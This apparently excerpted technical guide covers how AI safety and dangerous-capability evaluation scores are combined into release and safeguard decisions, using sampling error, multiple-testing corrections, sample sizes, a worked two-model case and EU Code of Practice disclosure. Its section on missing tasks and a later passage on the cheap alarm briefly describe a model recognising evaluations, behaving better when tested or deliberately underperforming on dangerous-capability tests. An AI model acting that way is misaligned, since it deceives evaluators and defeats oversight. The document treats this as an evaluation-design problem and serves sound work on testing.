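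Worst-case scores also depend on how hard the evaluator searches for failures. If a model has a 98% chance of handling each phrasing safely, independent of the others, it passes all of five phrasings 90% of the time but all of fifty only 36% of the time. A developer who tests thoroughly will therefore report a worse score than one who stops early, which gives developers a reason to test less. Using the same number and kind of attempts for every model, as EuroSafeAI does with its altered versions, removes that advantage. Noise in the scores also lowers the observed minimum, which the next section covers.

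The mean is less sensitive than the worst result to how many prompts an evaluator tries, provided the extra prompts are of the same kind. If the evaluator keeps adding prompts because they make the model fail, the mean also falls and no longer estimates how often the model fails in normal use. For this reason, OpenAI's twelve scores are hard to interpret as failure rates.

Counting rare, severe failures separately helps keep them visible. In *Evaluating Artificial Wisdom (AW)*, Piran (2026) proposes a method for judging advice from AI systems. It reports nine component scores first, then the lowest of them, and separately the share of test scenarios with a critical failure, such as ignoring a patient's known allergy. In an exploratory study of medical advice from six chatbots, which used an earlier version of the scoring, ranking by average and ranking by weakest domain gave similar but not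 identical orders (correlation 0.771). Piran adds that finding no critical failures cannot establish safety, and that no score under the method counts as authorisation to deploy a system.

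## Sampling error in minimums, maximums and multi-test gates

A task score comes from a limited number of items, so it depends partly on luck. Good and bad luck largely cancel out in a mean over many tasks, but the minimum tends to be a score lowered by bad luck, and the maximum a score raised by good luck.

### Why the lowest observed score is too low

Suppose a model's true score, the score it would get on unlimited similar items, is 0.70 on each of ten tasks. With 50 items per task, the standard error of each observed score (the typical size of its chance error) is $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3/50}$, or 0.065. On average, the lowest of the ten observed scores is about 0.60 and the highest about 0.80. Adding tasks widens this gap even if the true score on every task is still 0.70.

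| Tasks, each with a true score of 0.70 | Expected minimum | Expected maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.53 | 0.85 |

Adding items to each task narrows the gap slowly. With 200 items per task instead of 50, the expected minimum score across ten tasks rises only to 0.65.

van Hasselt (2013), in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value*, proves that the highest of several unbiased estimates is too high on average, unless every option that is truly best is certain to get the highest estimate. Equally good options, like the ten tasks above, are the worst case. The same holds in reverse for minimums. The bias can therefore differ greatly between models. In the opening example, model A scores 20 on task 5 and at least 88 on the others, so task 5 practically always comes last and A's minimum has almost no bias.

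Model B's five scores lie between 72 and 78. If those are its true scores and each task has 50 items, its lowest observed score will average about 67, and all five observed scores will reach 70 in about 37% of test runs. A safety gate that requires 70 on every task will therefore usually fail B, even though its true scores all meet the requirement. If the tasks measure dangerous skills instead, an alarm that uses the same rule will usually miss B.

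### False failures and false alarms

If each of ten independent tests wrongly fails a sound model 5% of the time, the model passes all ten with probability $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. A gate that requires passing every test therefore fails it about 40% of the time. Likewise, an alarm that any one of ten independent tests can trigger goes off for about 40% of harmless models if each test has a 5% false-alarm rate. Both 40% rates are lower when the tests' errors are positively correlated.

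Drug regulators face this problem when a trial measures several outcomes. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) describes a trial that counts as a success if the drug improves any one outcome. If each outcome has a 2.5% chance of a false success, the trial's overall chance of one is about 5% with two independent outcomes, 7% with three and 22% with ten.

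The simplest remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. Running ten tests at 0.5% each keeps the overall false-alarm rate at or below 5%, whether or not the tests are independent. But each test becomes less sensitive. A test that would detect a given danger 80% of the time at the 5% level detects it only about 46% of the time at 0.5%.

### Proving safety and proving danger

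Whether a gate needs this correction depends on which hypothesis the evaluator is trying to disprove. Statisticians call that the null hypothesis.

| | "Every category is safe" | "Some danger is present" |
|---|---|---|
| Null hypothesis | At least one category is unsafe | No category is dangerous |
| Evidence needed | Every test rejects the null for its category | At least one test does |
| Name | Intersection-union test | Union-intersection test |
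| Level for each of ten tests | 5% | 0.5% |

Berger (1980), in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, set out the intersection-union test for product inspection, and a journal version followed in 1982. The example was upholstery fabric, which has to meet separate standards for strength, colourfastness and fire resistance. The proof that no correction is necessary takes two lines. Suppose category $j$ is unsafe. A model can pass every test only if it passes the test for $j$, so

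$$P(\text{all tests pass}) \le P(\text{test } j \text{ passes}) \le 0.05.$$

Adding tests can only make a false pass less likely. A false pass is most likely when one category narrowly fails its standard and all the others are clearly safe. If two categories narrowly fail and their tests are independent, the chance of a false pass is 0.25%.

*Familial inference* (2022) traces the union-intersection test to a 1953 paper by Roy. In this test, by contrast, a false alarm on any one component test is enough to cause a false alarm overall. Each added test therefore increases the risk, and the evaluator has to make every test stricter to compensate.

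Berger's guarantee limits only the approval of unsafe models, so a ten-test gate may still reject 40% of sound ones. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes how Spotify decides whether to release a product change. Some of its metrics are guardrails, and the company must show that none has worsened by more than a set margin. The paper shows that these tests need no correction for false approvals, but each needs more *power*, the chance of passing a product that deserves to pass. If each of ten independent tests has 80% power, a sound product passes all ten only 11% of the time. Raising that to 80% requires about 98% power on each test, which takes more than twice as many items.

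*p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) notes that researchers may also gain power by raising the significance level of each test. This is a poor choice for a safety gate, because with each test at the 20% level, a model that is clearly safe in nine categories and narrowly unsafe in the tenth would pass almost 20% of the time.

When the aim is to show danger, combining the evidence from all the tests can help. Suppose each of ten independent tests comes out one standard error above what a harmless model would score. No single result is close to significant, but together they are 3.2 standard errors above, which would happen by chance less than one time in a thousand. *A general approach to construct powerful tests for intersections of one-sided null-hypotheses* (2025) found that a combined test of two hypotheses can have more power than one based on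 the smallest p-value. It also warns that a combined test can reject the joint null hypothesis when no single test rejects its own. An evaluator would then know that something is probably wrong, but not in which category.

Small samples have opposite effects on the two procedures. With ten prompts per category, an evaluator can hardly ever prove that a model is safe, so the procedure that requires this proof keeps the model blocked. The other procedure raises an alarm only when the evaluator proves danger, and so few prompts will miss all but the most obvious danger. A developer who treats the missing alarm as proof of safety is claiming to have rejected the hypothesis that the model is unsafe, without having collected the evidence to reject it.

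### How many prompts a safety claim needs

If a model fails on a share $p$ of prompts, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ independent prompts is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Bounding the failure rate at 1% takes 299 prompts without a failure. Spreading 300 prompts evenly over 12 hazard categories gives 25 for each, and seeing no failures in a category then bounds its rate at only 11%. Bounding every category at 1% takes about 300 prompts in each, or 3,600 in total.

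By Berger's argument, clean results on all of them let an evaluator conclude that all 12 rates are below 1%, with at most a 5% risk of error. If the evaluator wants to publish a separate bound for each category, with 95% confidence that all 12 bounds hold, the Bonferroni correction raises the number to 546 per category, or 6,552 in total.

Requiring zero failures also rejects very good models. A model that fails on 0.1% of prompts in every category has a tenth of the failure rate the standard allows, but would pass all 12 categories only 3% of the time. Using more prompts and allowing a few failures lets such models pass much more often while keeping the risk of a false pass at 5%.

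| Failures allowed per category | Prompts per category | Prompts in total | Chance that the good model passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 3,588 | 3% |
| 1 | 473 | 5,676 | 36% |
| 2 | 628 | 7,536 | 73% |
| 3 | 773 | 9,276 | 91% |

The evaluator has to choose the row before running the test. Moving down a row after each failure would give an unsafe model several chances to pass.

Comparing two models also takes large samples. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculates that detecting a difference of 3 percentage points 80% of the time takes about 970 questions under plausible assumptions. That figure already accounts for the precision gained by giving both models the same questions and analysing the difference on each one. A developer who wants to detect a 3-point decline in any of 12 categories would need roughly 970 questions in each category.

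### Related prompts and small suites

All these numbers rest on the assumption that prompts are independent, but many test suites contain groups of related prompts. Miller recommends *clustered standard errors*, which allow for similar results within a group. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error for one set of results was 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 under the ordinary formula.

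Survey statisticians measure the loss of information from grouped items by the *design effect*, $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of items per group and $\rho$ is the correlation between results in the same group. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) estimated $\rho$ at 0.74 for a small model on GSM-Symbolic, a mathematics test with many variants of each problem template. With ten variants per template, the design effect is 7.7, so 100 problems give about as much information as 13 independent ones. In repeated draws of 100 problems, the standard deviation of the score was 9.2 points when the problems came from ten templates and 2.7 points when they came from 100 templates.

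Groups matter less on SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from 12 software projects. Qiu found that 40 tasks from two projects were about as informative as 26 tasks chosen at random.

Safety tests that reword each request resemble the mathematics templates. Suppose the 300 prompts in a category are ten rewordings of each of 30 requests. If the model responds the same way to all rewordings of a request, 300 passes provide only as much evidence as passes on 30 independent prompts, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 10% instead of 1%. An evaluator with a fixed budget should therefore add requests before adding rewordings, unless the purpose is to test the effect of wording.

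Agent test suites are often small because each task is expensive to build and run. The usual 95% interval, the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, works badly on small suites. Its width shrinks to zero when a model gets everything right or everything wrong, as Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. In their simulations with 100 questions, these intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time, and less often on smaller suites.

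Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which stays between 0 and 100%. If a model fails none of 20 tasks, the Wilson interval for its failure rate runs from 0 to 16%. On OpenAI's cyber range, GPT-5.2-Codex passed 8 of 11 scenarios and its predecessor passed 9. If the 11 scenarios are a fair sample of a wider set, the Wilson intervals for the two pass rates are 43% to 90% and 52% to 95%, so the gap in scores is weak evidence of a real difference.

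### Better estimates of the worst task

The most direct remedy for a noisy minimum is to collect more items for the lowest-scoring task. In the example with ten equal tasks, the lowest score averages 0.60, but 50 new items for that task would average 0.70. Pooling the old and new items gives 0.65, so half the bias remains. Using only the new items removes this bias, but van Hasselt shows that choosing an option on some of the data and scoring it on the rest produces a bias in the opposite direction. For a minimum, this means the estimate is too high on average whenever the first round may have picked the wrong task.

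Retesting is dangerous if the developer repeats only failed tests and keeps the first pass. An unsafe category with a 5% chance of passing each time has a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten tries.

Repeating the same questions helps less than adding new ones, because it reduces random variation in the model's answers but not in the choice of questions. In Miller's example, where difficulty varies evenly from impossible to trivial, four attempts per question remove half of the variance, and unlimited attempts would remove two thirds.

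*Shrinkage* corrects the lowest score using the scores on the other tasks. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) shows that when a model's accuracy is compared between groups of people, the observed variance between groups exceeds the true variance by the average sampling variance. Suppose ten task scores have a mean of 0.70, a variance of 0.0100 and a minimum of 0.50. With 50 items per task, sampling error contributes about 0.0042 of the variance, leaving 0.0058, or 58%. A simple shrinkage estimate keeps 58% of each score's distance from the mean, so the minimum rises to 0.58.

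Shrinkage improves the estimates on average, but it assumes that the lowest task is broadly like the others. If a model truly handles one hazard much worse than the others, shrinkage overstates its score there, so a category with a true score of 0.50 could pass a threshold of 0.55. Shrinkage therefore suits comparisons of many tasks better than decisions about whether the model is safe on each one.

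Replacing the minimum with a task percentile or expected shortfall reduces the effect of adding tasks. In the table, every task again has 50 items and a true score of 0.70.

| Summary | Expected value, 10 tasks | Expected value, 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Expected shortfall, worst 20% | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| 20th task percentile | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Mean | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Expected shortfall and the percentile are still too low, but they barely change as the suite grows, so they allow fairer comparisons between suites of different sizes. However, the percentile can miss a single catastrophic category, and expected shortfall can average it with less severe ones.

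Bootstrap intervals are a common way to show uncertainty. The evaluator draws many new samples from the observed items, recalculates the summary each time and reports the range of results. For a minimum, this adds a second downward bias, because resampling adds noise to scores that already contain sampling error. In the ten-task example, the true value is 0.70, the observed minimum averages 0.60 and the resampled minimums average about 0.56. Lum and colleagues found the same problem in measures of the gap between groups. On census income data, differences in accuracy were significant under the usual methods but not under their corrected method.

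Combining the intervals of the separate tasks works better. The lowest of the ten 95% lower limits is a valid lower limit for the true minimum without correction, for the same reason that Berger's test needs none. For an upper limit, the evaluator takes the lowest of the ten upper limits but calculates each at 99.5%, because bad luck on any one task could make the lowest limit too low. If the lowest score is 30 out of 50, Wilson limits put the true minimum between 48% and 76%, with about 90% confidence. An interval that wide is a good reason to collect more data before failing a model on its minimum.

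When tasks belong to families, the bootstrap has to resample whole families, but the resulting intervals are unreliable when there are few families. Qiu's 95% bootstrap intervals contained the target score 85% of the time with ten templates, 53% with two software projects and never with one. Qiu instead estimates the correlation within families from earlier results and widens the ordinary interval accordingly. This raised coverage to at least 93% for single-attempt scores, but coverage for pass@16 was as low as 76%. Results from three earlier systems were nearly as good as results from ten for planning the SWE-bench evaluation of a typical new system.

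An interval also covers only the variation that the evaluator resampled. *Ranking Models Across a Benchmark*, from evaluma's software manual, resamples repeated runs on a fixed set of datasets. Its intervals show whether new runs could change the ranking, but not whether other datasets could.

### Missing tasks and deliberate underperformance

None of these methods accounts for hazards that nobody tested. In *The Illusion of Evaluation*, a Microsoft paper, Palia, Gully and Brooks (2026) argue that a clean result is evidence that hazards are absent only if the evaluator can justify the population of cases, the sampling method and assumptions about how often users meet those cases. Suppose 2% of real requests are of a kind missing from the test, and the model handles half of them unsafely. Those failures add one percentage point to its overall failure rate, however many prompts the evaluator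 used.

Attackers make the problem worse because they look for whatever the test left out. Palia and colleagues therefore treat adversarial tests as evidence about the testers' search, and warn against reading the failure rate as how often the system would fail in real use.

Sample size also stops being a reliable guide to confidence if a model recognises a test and behaves differently. Suppose it recognises 90% of the 300 prompts in a category as tests and behaves better than usual on those. Only the other 30 are evidence about its normal behaviour, and a clean result on them bounds the failure rate at 10%. If it recognises every prompt, even a million clean results would give no bound. The same applies to low scores on dangerous-capability tests, which a model could produce on purpose.

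A confirmed failure can matter even when nobody can estimate how often it would happen. Palia and colleagues give the example of a model that provides usable help with a chemical weapon. One verified case may be enough to justify restricting access.

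## Choosing a rule for a decision, with a worked case

Palia and colleagues warn that evidence good enough for one decision may be too weak for another. A single confirmed failure, for instance, doesn't show which of two models is safer. The choice of aggregation rule also depends on the decision, so the seven steps below start with the decision and choose the rule at step 4.

A hypothetical case illustrates all the steps. A developer has two finished models, M1 and M2, and must decide whether each needs stronger safeguards against a particular serious harm, and which it can release. Causing the harm takes three skills. A model's danger scores are the percentage of tasks it completes on the first attempt, and its safety scores are the percentage of requests it handles properly.

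| Model | Skill 1 | Skill 2 | Skill 3 | Mean danger | Safety in four categories | Mean safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 90 | 85 | 35 | 70 | 99, 98, 97, 80 | 93.5 |
| M2 | 68 | 66 | 64 | 66 | 95, 94, 93, 92 | 93.5 |

### 1. Name the decision and its owner

No action follows from answering "Which model is more dangerous?", so the question does not yet describe a decision. Palia and colleagues recommend writing down the proposed action, the alternatives and the exact claim that would justify the action. Safeguards are justified if a plausible user could cause the harm with this model's help, and release is justified if the model behaves acceptably in every category.

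The record should also name the person who answers for a mistake. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) allows the heads of research or product to own the risks while an executive with no responsibility for either area monitors the process and carries out the risk assessments. That separation is useful here because the choice of rule can determine which model goes on sale. The risk officer should set the rule, even if the head of product decides on the release.

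### 2. State what each error costs

The developer can make two errors about safeguards. A *false alarm* puts them on a harmless model, which costs money and blocks some legitimate users. A *miss* leaves a dangerous model without them. Let $p$ be the probability that the model is dangerous, $C_F$ the cost of a false alarm and $C_M$ the cost of a miss. The expected cost of adding safeguards is $(1-p)C_F$, and the expected cost of going without them is $pC_M$. Adding them is the cheaper choice when

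$$pC_M > (1-p)C_F, \quad \text{which means} \quad p > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}.$$

If a miss costs 20 times as much as a false alarm, the developer should act once the probability exceeds 1/21, or about 4.8%.

The net loss from a miss is the harm that safeguards would have prevented, minus what the safeguards would have cost. Suppose the harm is 42 times the cost of the safeguards, and the safeguards would prevent half of it. The net loss is then 21 − 1 = 20 times the cost of the safeguards.

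The formula explains why a developer may add safeguards before anyone has shown that a model is dangerous. Suppose reviewers put the probability that a model is dangerous at 10% before testing, and the tests flag 80% of dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones. A flag raises the probability to 31%. The model is still probably harmless, but the developer should add safeguards. If the tests raise no flag, the probability falls to 2.7% and the developer can leave them off.

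If the reviewers had started at 20%, a result without a flag would lower the probability only to 5.9%. Safeguards would be worthwhile after either result, so this test would not change the decision, and the developer could either use a better test or decide without one.

Nobody knows exactly how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm, so it helps to try several ratios. A ratio of 10 puts the line at 9.1%, and a ratio of 50 puts it at 2.0%. At 31% the developer should act under both ratios, but at 5.9% only under the ratio of 50. The ratio also depends on the action. Withdrawing a product that millions of people already use does a lot of harm if the alarm is false, and if a miss would be only four times as bad, the line is 20%.

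### 3. Work out how the tasks produce the outcome

The harm requires all three skills, so if the steps are independent, the chance of completing the whole job is the product of their success rates. That chance also depends on which skills the user already has. This table assumes that users always succeed at those.

| User | With M1 | With M2 |
|---|---|---|
| Has none of the skills | 27% | 29% |
| Already has skill 1 | 30% | 42% |
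| Already has skill 2 | 32% | 44% |
| Already has skill 3 | 77% | 45% |

The models help a beginner about equally, but M1 is far more useful to someone who already has skill 3. If the developer released both, a beginner who used M1 for the first two skills and M2 for the third would succeed 49% of the time, which testing each model separately would not show.

Suppose the developer considers a 40% chance of completing the job unacceptable. Neither model reaches that line on its own if only beginners are a realistic threat, but both do if people with skill 3 are too. The verdict on both models therefore depends on which users the developer should worry about, and this can't be determined from test scores. In this case, the developer's experts think people with skill 3 are a realistic threat.

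### 4. Choose a rule for each layer

| Layer | Danger tests | Safety tests |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts at one task | At least one success within the tries an attacker could make | No failure within the same number of tries |
| Tasks within a skill or category | Mean | Mean, with grave failures listed separately |
| Skills or categories | Chance of completing the whole job | A floor in every category |
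| Users | The plausible user with the highest chance | The same floors for everyone |

The rule for combining attempts at a task, which applies before skill scores are combined, can also change a verdict. If M1 gets three independent tries at every task and there is a reliable way to recognise success, its score on skill 3 rises from 35 to 73. M1 would then reach a threshold of 60 on every skill, whereas with single attempts it falls 25 points short on skill 3.

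Allowing three attempts also changes the safety result. If a model is equally likely to fail on every request in a category, M1's chances of handling all three attempts properly are 97%, 94%, 91% and 51%, while M2's are 86%, 83%, 80% and 78%. With single attempts, only M1 falls below a floor of 90. With three, M1 falls below it in one category and M2 in all four. A floor is therefore of little use unless it specifies the number of attempts. The remaining steps use the single-attempt scores.

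The top layer combines the danger and safety verdicts. A report by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre proposes a "dual-trigger framework" that uses capability triggers and safety benchmarks to identify systemic risks. Suppose the capability trigger in this case is a score of at least 60 on every skill, which only M2 reaches, and the safety trigger is a score below 90 in any category, which only M1 has. A rule requiring both triggers would flag neither model, while a rule requiring only one would flag both.

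### 5. Fix the lines and the missing-data rules in advance

The developer has to set the thresholds before seeing the results, or it could move them to suit a model it wants to sell. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* describes the code's risk tiers as pre-commitment, because companies have to decide in advance which levels of capability would be unacceptable.

The wording of a line can also change the verdict. M1's mean danger score is exactly 70, so M1 crosses a line of "at least 70" but not one of "more than 70". The code also requires a safety margin for errors in testing and for later improvements in the model. A five-point margin would lower the line on the mean to 65, which M2 also crosses.

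A threshold can provide stronger evidence in one direction than in the other. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) gives a sample answer for developers who report chemical and biological tests. In it, a score below 60% on an easy multiple-choice test is strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level laboratory skill, because even novices score 60%. A score of 60% or more is only weak evidence that the model has the skill, and further tests are needed.

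Missing results need their own rule. Suppose the test of skill 3 crashed for M1. If the developer counts the missing score as zero, M1's mean falls to 58, below the line of 70. If the developer leaves the test out, the mean rises to 87.5. On the safety tests, leaving out M1's fourth category would let it meet a floor of 90 in every remaining category.

*RAIL*, the system for grading the maturity of AI technologies, treats missing information as neutral and lowers a grade only for an explicit gap in the evidence. This is reasonable for grading a project from a written description, since few descriptions cover everything. In a release gate, however, it would reward a developer for not running a test. A missing safety score should therefore block approval, and a missing danger score should mean that the capability has not been ruled out. *ADMITBench* treats an empty set of checks as a configuration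 error instead of scoring it as zero, so someone has to fix the problem.

### 6. Recompute under rival rules

The developer can now apply the chosen rules along with others that a reasonable person might defend. It should list these other rules in advance too.

| Danger rule | M1 | M2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of at least 70 | **Alarm** (70) | No alarm (66) |
| Every skill at least 60 | No alarm (lowest is 35) | **Alarm** (lowest is 64) |
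| Any skill at least 60 | **Alarm** (90) | **Alarm** (68) |
| A beginner succeeds at least 40% of the time | No alarm (27%) | No alarm (29%) |
| A person with skill 3 succeeds at least 40% of the time | **Alarm** (77%) | **Alarm** (45%) |

| Safety rule | M1 | M2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of at least 90 | Passes (93.5) | Passes (93.5) |
| Every category at least 90 | **Fails** (80) | Passes (92) |

The danger rules produce every possible pair of verdicts. Counting the rules that raise an alarm would not resolve the disagreement, because the count depends on which rules are on the list. The developer should follow the rule that fits step 3 and use the others to see which assumptions matter. The two rules based on the whole job differ only in the assumed user, so better evidence about likely attackers would help more than another hundred test questions.

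Readers may need help to interpret such a table. In the user survey for *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, 17 of the 21 participants rated their ability to tell whether the dashboard was showing average or worst-case scores at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were less confident about how that choice affects rankings.

### 7. Report the binding task and every reversal

A verdict's *binding task* is the one whose score must change for the verdict to change. For M1's safety verdict, it is the fourth category, where M1 needs 10 more points to pass. Under the rule that requires 60 on every skill, M1's binding task is skill 3. M2 has no single binding task under the mean rule, because 12 more points anywhere would raise its mean to 70.

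If a report names the binding task, the developer knows what to fix and outsiders can see how close the verdict was. But if a model fails in several places, naming only that task can hide the other problems. *ADMITBench* therefore requires a report to give both the first failed gate and the full list of failed checks.

In this case, the developer adds safeguards to both models, releases M2 and holds M1 back until it improves in the fourth category. The developer's report should say that M1 would have passed on average safety, and that neither model would have raised an alarm if beginners were the only threat. It should also say that releasing M1 later would give beginners the 49% chance from step 3, so the second release needs its own assessment.

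### Rules for six common decisions

| Decision | Rule to start from | Reason | Main exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a model for known work | Mean, weighted by the amount of each kind of work | Results on separate tasks add up | If the tasks are steps in one job, test the whole job |
| Tracking progress | Latent score | Harder tests can join without starting a new series | A weighted mean is simpler for a fixed suite with scores far from the maximum |
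| Forecasting an ability | The latest date among the necessary skills | The ability is incomplete until the last skill arrives | If any one skill is enough, take the earliest date |
| Declaring a dangerous capability | The chance that a plausible user completes the whole job | The threshold concerns an outcome | One confirmed real success can settle the matter |
| Approving a release | A floor in every grave category, then a weighted score | Good conduct on one hazard does not undo harm from another | Average the minor hazards |
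| Ordering further tests | Any-sufficient alarm with a low line | A needless test costs little | Skip the test if no result would change the decision |

To apply the first row to the case, suppose the three skills are unrelated office tasks. A buyer with equal amounts of each task would choose M1, because its mean is four points higher. M2 would be the better choice if the third task made up more than about 41% of the work and the other two shared the rest equally.

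Tracking progress with a single summary of a small suite is risky. If M2 had replaced M1, the mean would have fallen by 4 points and the minimum would have risen by 29. Forecasting from a single summary has the same problem, because M1's mean has already reached 70 while its score on skill 3 is still 25 points short of 60.

Declaring a dangerous capability and protecting against it are separate decisions with different consequences. A developer can wait for strong evidence before publicly declaring the capability if its safeguards start at the low probability from step 2. But if its policy adds safeguards only after a declaration, it has to declare at that same low probability, because otherwise a model with a 30% chance of being dangerous would have no safeguards.

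A developer that sets floors for a release should also limit unnecessary refusals. It should set floors only for harms serious enough to stop a release, because each extra floor makes a sound model more likely to fail.

### Floors first, then weights

When a release rule puts floors before a weighted score, the score only ranks the models that pass. Here, only M2 passes the safety floors, so there is nothing to rank. If M1's developer retrained it and its scores became 96, 95, 94 and 90, both models would pass, and the developer could compare them by price, speed and usefulness.

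*ADMITBench*, which applies the same order to industrial advice, calculates the total from five part-scores:

$$A = 0.15s_1 + 0.15s_2 + 0.20s_3 + 0.30s_4 + 0.20s_5.$$

The heaviest weight goes to $s_4$, which measures the physical consequences of the advice. The score $s_5$ measures how useful the advice is compared with other acceptable advice. The paper stresses that these weights are specific to one release of the framework and recommends reporting how the total changes under other plausible weights.

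When advice fails a gate, the software records its total as "None" instead of zero. A zero would put unacceptable advice on the same scale as acceptable advice and allow it to be included in an average. Suppose a system's advice scores 0.9 in half its cases and fails a gate in the other half. With zeros, its average would be 0.45, only slightly below that of a harmless but mediocre system that scores 0.5 in every case, so the averages would barely distinguish unacceptable advice from dull advice.

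Withholding the total creates a different problem, because failures drop out of the average. If a reader averages only the remaining totals, the unreliable system scores 0.9 and beats a rival that passes every gate and scores 0.8. The averages are comparable only when reported with the share of advice that passed the gates, so the recommended reports include the number of failures at each gate.

Floors also produce different verdicts for nearly equal scores. With a floor of 90, a model that scores 89.9 fails and one that scores 90 passes, though the difference is usually smaller than the sampling error. Letting a good score on another test make up for the missing 0.1 would defeat the purpose of the floor, which is to prevent that trade.

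### A cheap alarm followed by a stricter test

Thorough danger tests can take experts weeks, so developers can't run them on every version of a model. They can use a quick any-sufficient alarm to select the versions that need them. The European Commission's code has a similar structure. Signatories run lighter evaluations at set points, such as amounts of training compute, and use the results to decide whether to look more closely. They must still carry out a full assessment before putting a model on the market.

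Suppose a developer trains 1,000 versions, of which 100 are dangerous. The alarm goes off for 90% of the dangerous versions and 30% of the harmless ones. The stricter test confirms the alarm for 90% of the dangerous versions it is run on and 10% of the harmless ones, and its errors are independent of the alarm's.

| Group | Versions | Dangerous | Share dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 640 | 10 | 1.6% |
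| Alarm, before the stricter test | 360 | 90 | 25% |
| Alarm, cleared by the stricter test | 252 | 9 | 3.6% |
| Alarm, confirmed by the stricter test | 108 | 81 | 75% |

The developer runs the expensive test 360 times instead of 1,000. A quarter of the versions that set off the alarm are dangerous, well above the 4.8% line from step 2, so safeguards should start as soon as the alarm goes off. The safeguards can be lifted if the stricter test clears the version. Waiting for confirmation before adding them would leave 90 dangerous versions unprotected in the meantime.

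The stricter test must be good enough to justify removing the safeguards. If it confirmed only 80% of the dangerous versions, 6.9% of the cleared versions would be dangerous and the safeguards would have to stay. They would also have to stay if the two tests tended to miss the same models, for example because a model recognises both as tests and deliberately does badly.

### Changing the rule after the results

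The clearest misuse is to switch rules after seeing the scores. The mean rule raises an alarm only for M1, and the rule that requires 60 on every skill raises one only for M2. A developer who can choose a rule for each model can clear both, with a reasonable argument for each choice. The developer could use the second rule for M1, arguing that a missing skill makes it harmless, and the mean rule for M2, arguing that no single skill should decide the verdict.

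Retiring tests can have the same effect. If the developer drops the test of skill 1 because M1 has nearly mastered it, M1's mean danger score falls from 70 to 60 and the alarm stops, even though M1 is as capable as before. The tests that models pass raise the mean, so routinely retiring them steadily weakens the alarm.

A developer can also compare a score from one rule with a threshold set for another. M1 failed the requirement of 90% in every category because it scored 80% in one of them. The developer could still make it sound like a pass by writing "M1 handles 93.5% of requests safely, above our requirement of 90%".

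All three practices are sometimes legitimate. Someone may find wrong answers in a test, or learn that attackers can easily get help with skill 3. A saturated test stops measuring improvement. The mean is the right figure for describing ordinary use, as long as the gate's result appears beside it.

Several practices make it easier to tell a legitimate change from a convenient one. The developer can publish the verdict under both the old and new rules, and apply the new rule to earlier models too. It can keep the last result from a retired danger test until a harder replacement is ready, so that M1 would still count as having reached the line on skill 1. It also helps to ask whether the developer would have made the same change if the change had moved the verdict the other way.

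Another protection is to limit who can change a verdict and in which direction. In *RAIL*, a chief reviewer can lower a technology's grade but never raise it above the rule's limits. For a release gate, this would let reviewers block a model that passed but not approve one that failed. A faulty test could then block a good model indefinitely. Correcting the test and rerunning it for every model would solve this, and although it takes longer than making an exception, it doesn't favour the model that failed.

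### What developers have to disclose

The EU code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's web page on it, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rules on combining evidence. The experts who led the drafting had assumed the chapter would apply to about 5 to 15 providers, according to their statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

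The code requires each signatory to choose measurable risk tiers, describe how it will use them to judge each risk and the overall risk, and justify that method. It does not prescribe an aggregation rule, so a developer could use a mean, a minimum or expert judgement, but it has to explain the choice in its safety framework. If the developer later changes the framework, it has to record how and why in a changelog.

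Before release, the signatory sends the EU's AI Office a report on the model. The report has to contain:

- all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, with an account of how the evaluators scored them
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
- a detailed justification for accepting the risks, including the safety margins
- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold
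- a description of how the company decided to proceed.

The code does set an all-required rule in one place. A developer can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than an already assessed reference model only if it scores no higher than the reference model on every relevant light benchmark, apart from negligible differences. It must also meet other conditions, such as having no materially different risk scenario. If the new model qualifies for every risk, the developer is exempt from some duties, including updating the model's report every six months.

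If M1 were the reference model, M2 would fail this test, because it scores 64 on skill 3 and M1 scores only 35. M2 would pass a comparison of means, because its mean is 66 and M1's is 70. The stricter rule is better here, since M2 helps beginners and anyone who already has skill 1 or skill 2 more than M1 does.

The public sees much less than the AI Office. Signatories have to publish summaries only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. A summary that describes the results in general terms may satisfy the code without giving outsiders enough detail to recompute the verdict.

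STREAM has 28 criteria for how published reports should describe a chemical or biological benchmark, and several concern how the scores lead to a verdict. For each test, a report should state which score ranges would indicate that a capability is present or absent, and whether the developer set them before or after running the test. It should give representative statistics, such as the mean or maximum, along with the uncertainty and the number of runs. For the tests as a whole, it should explain how the evidence supports the conclusion, state what results would have disproved that conclusion, and describe notable disagreements about the interpretation.

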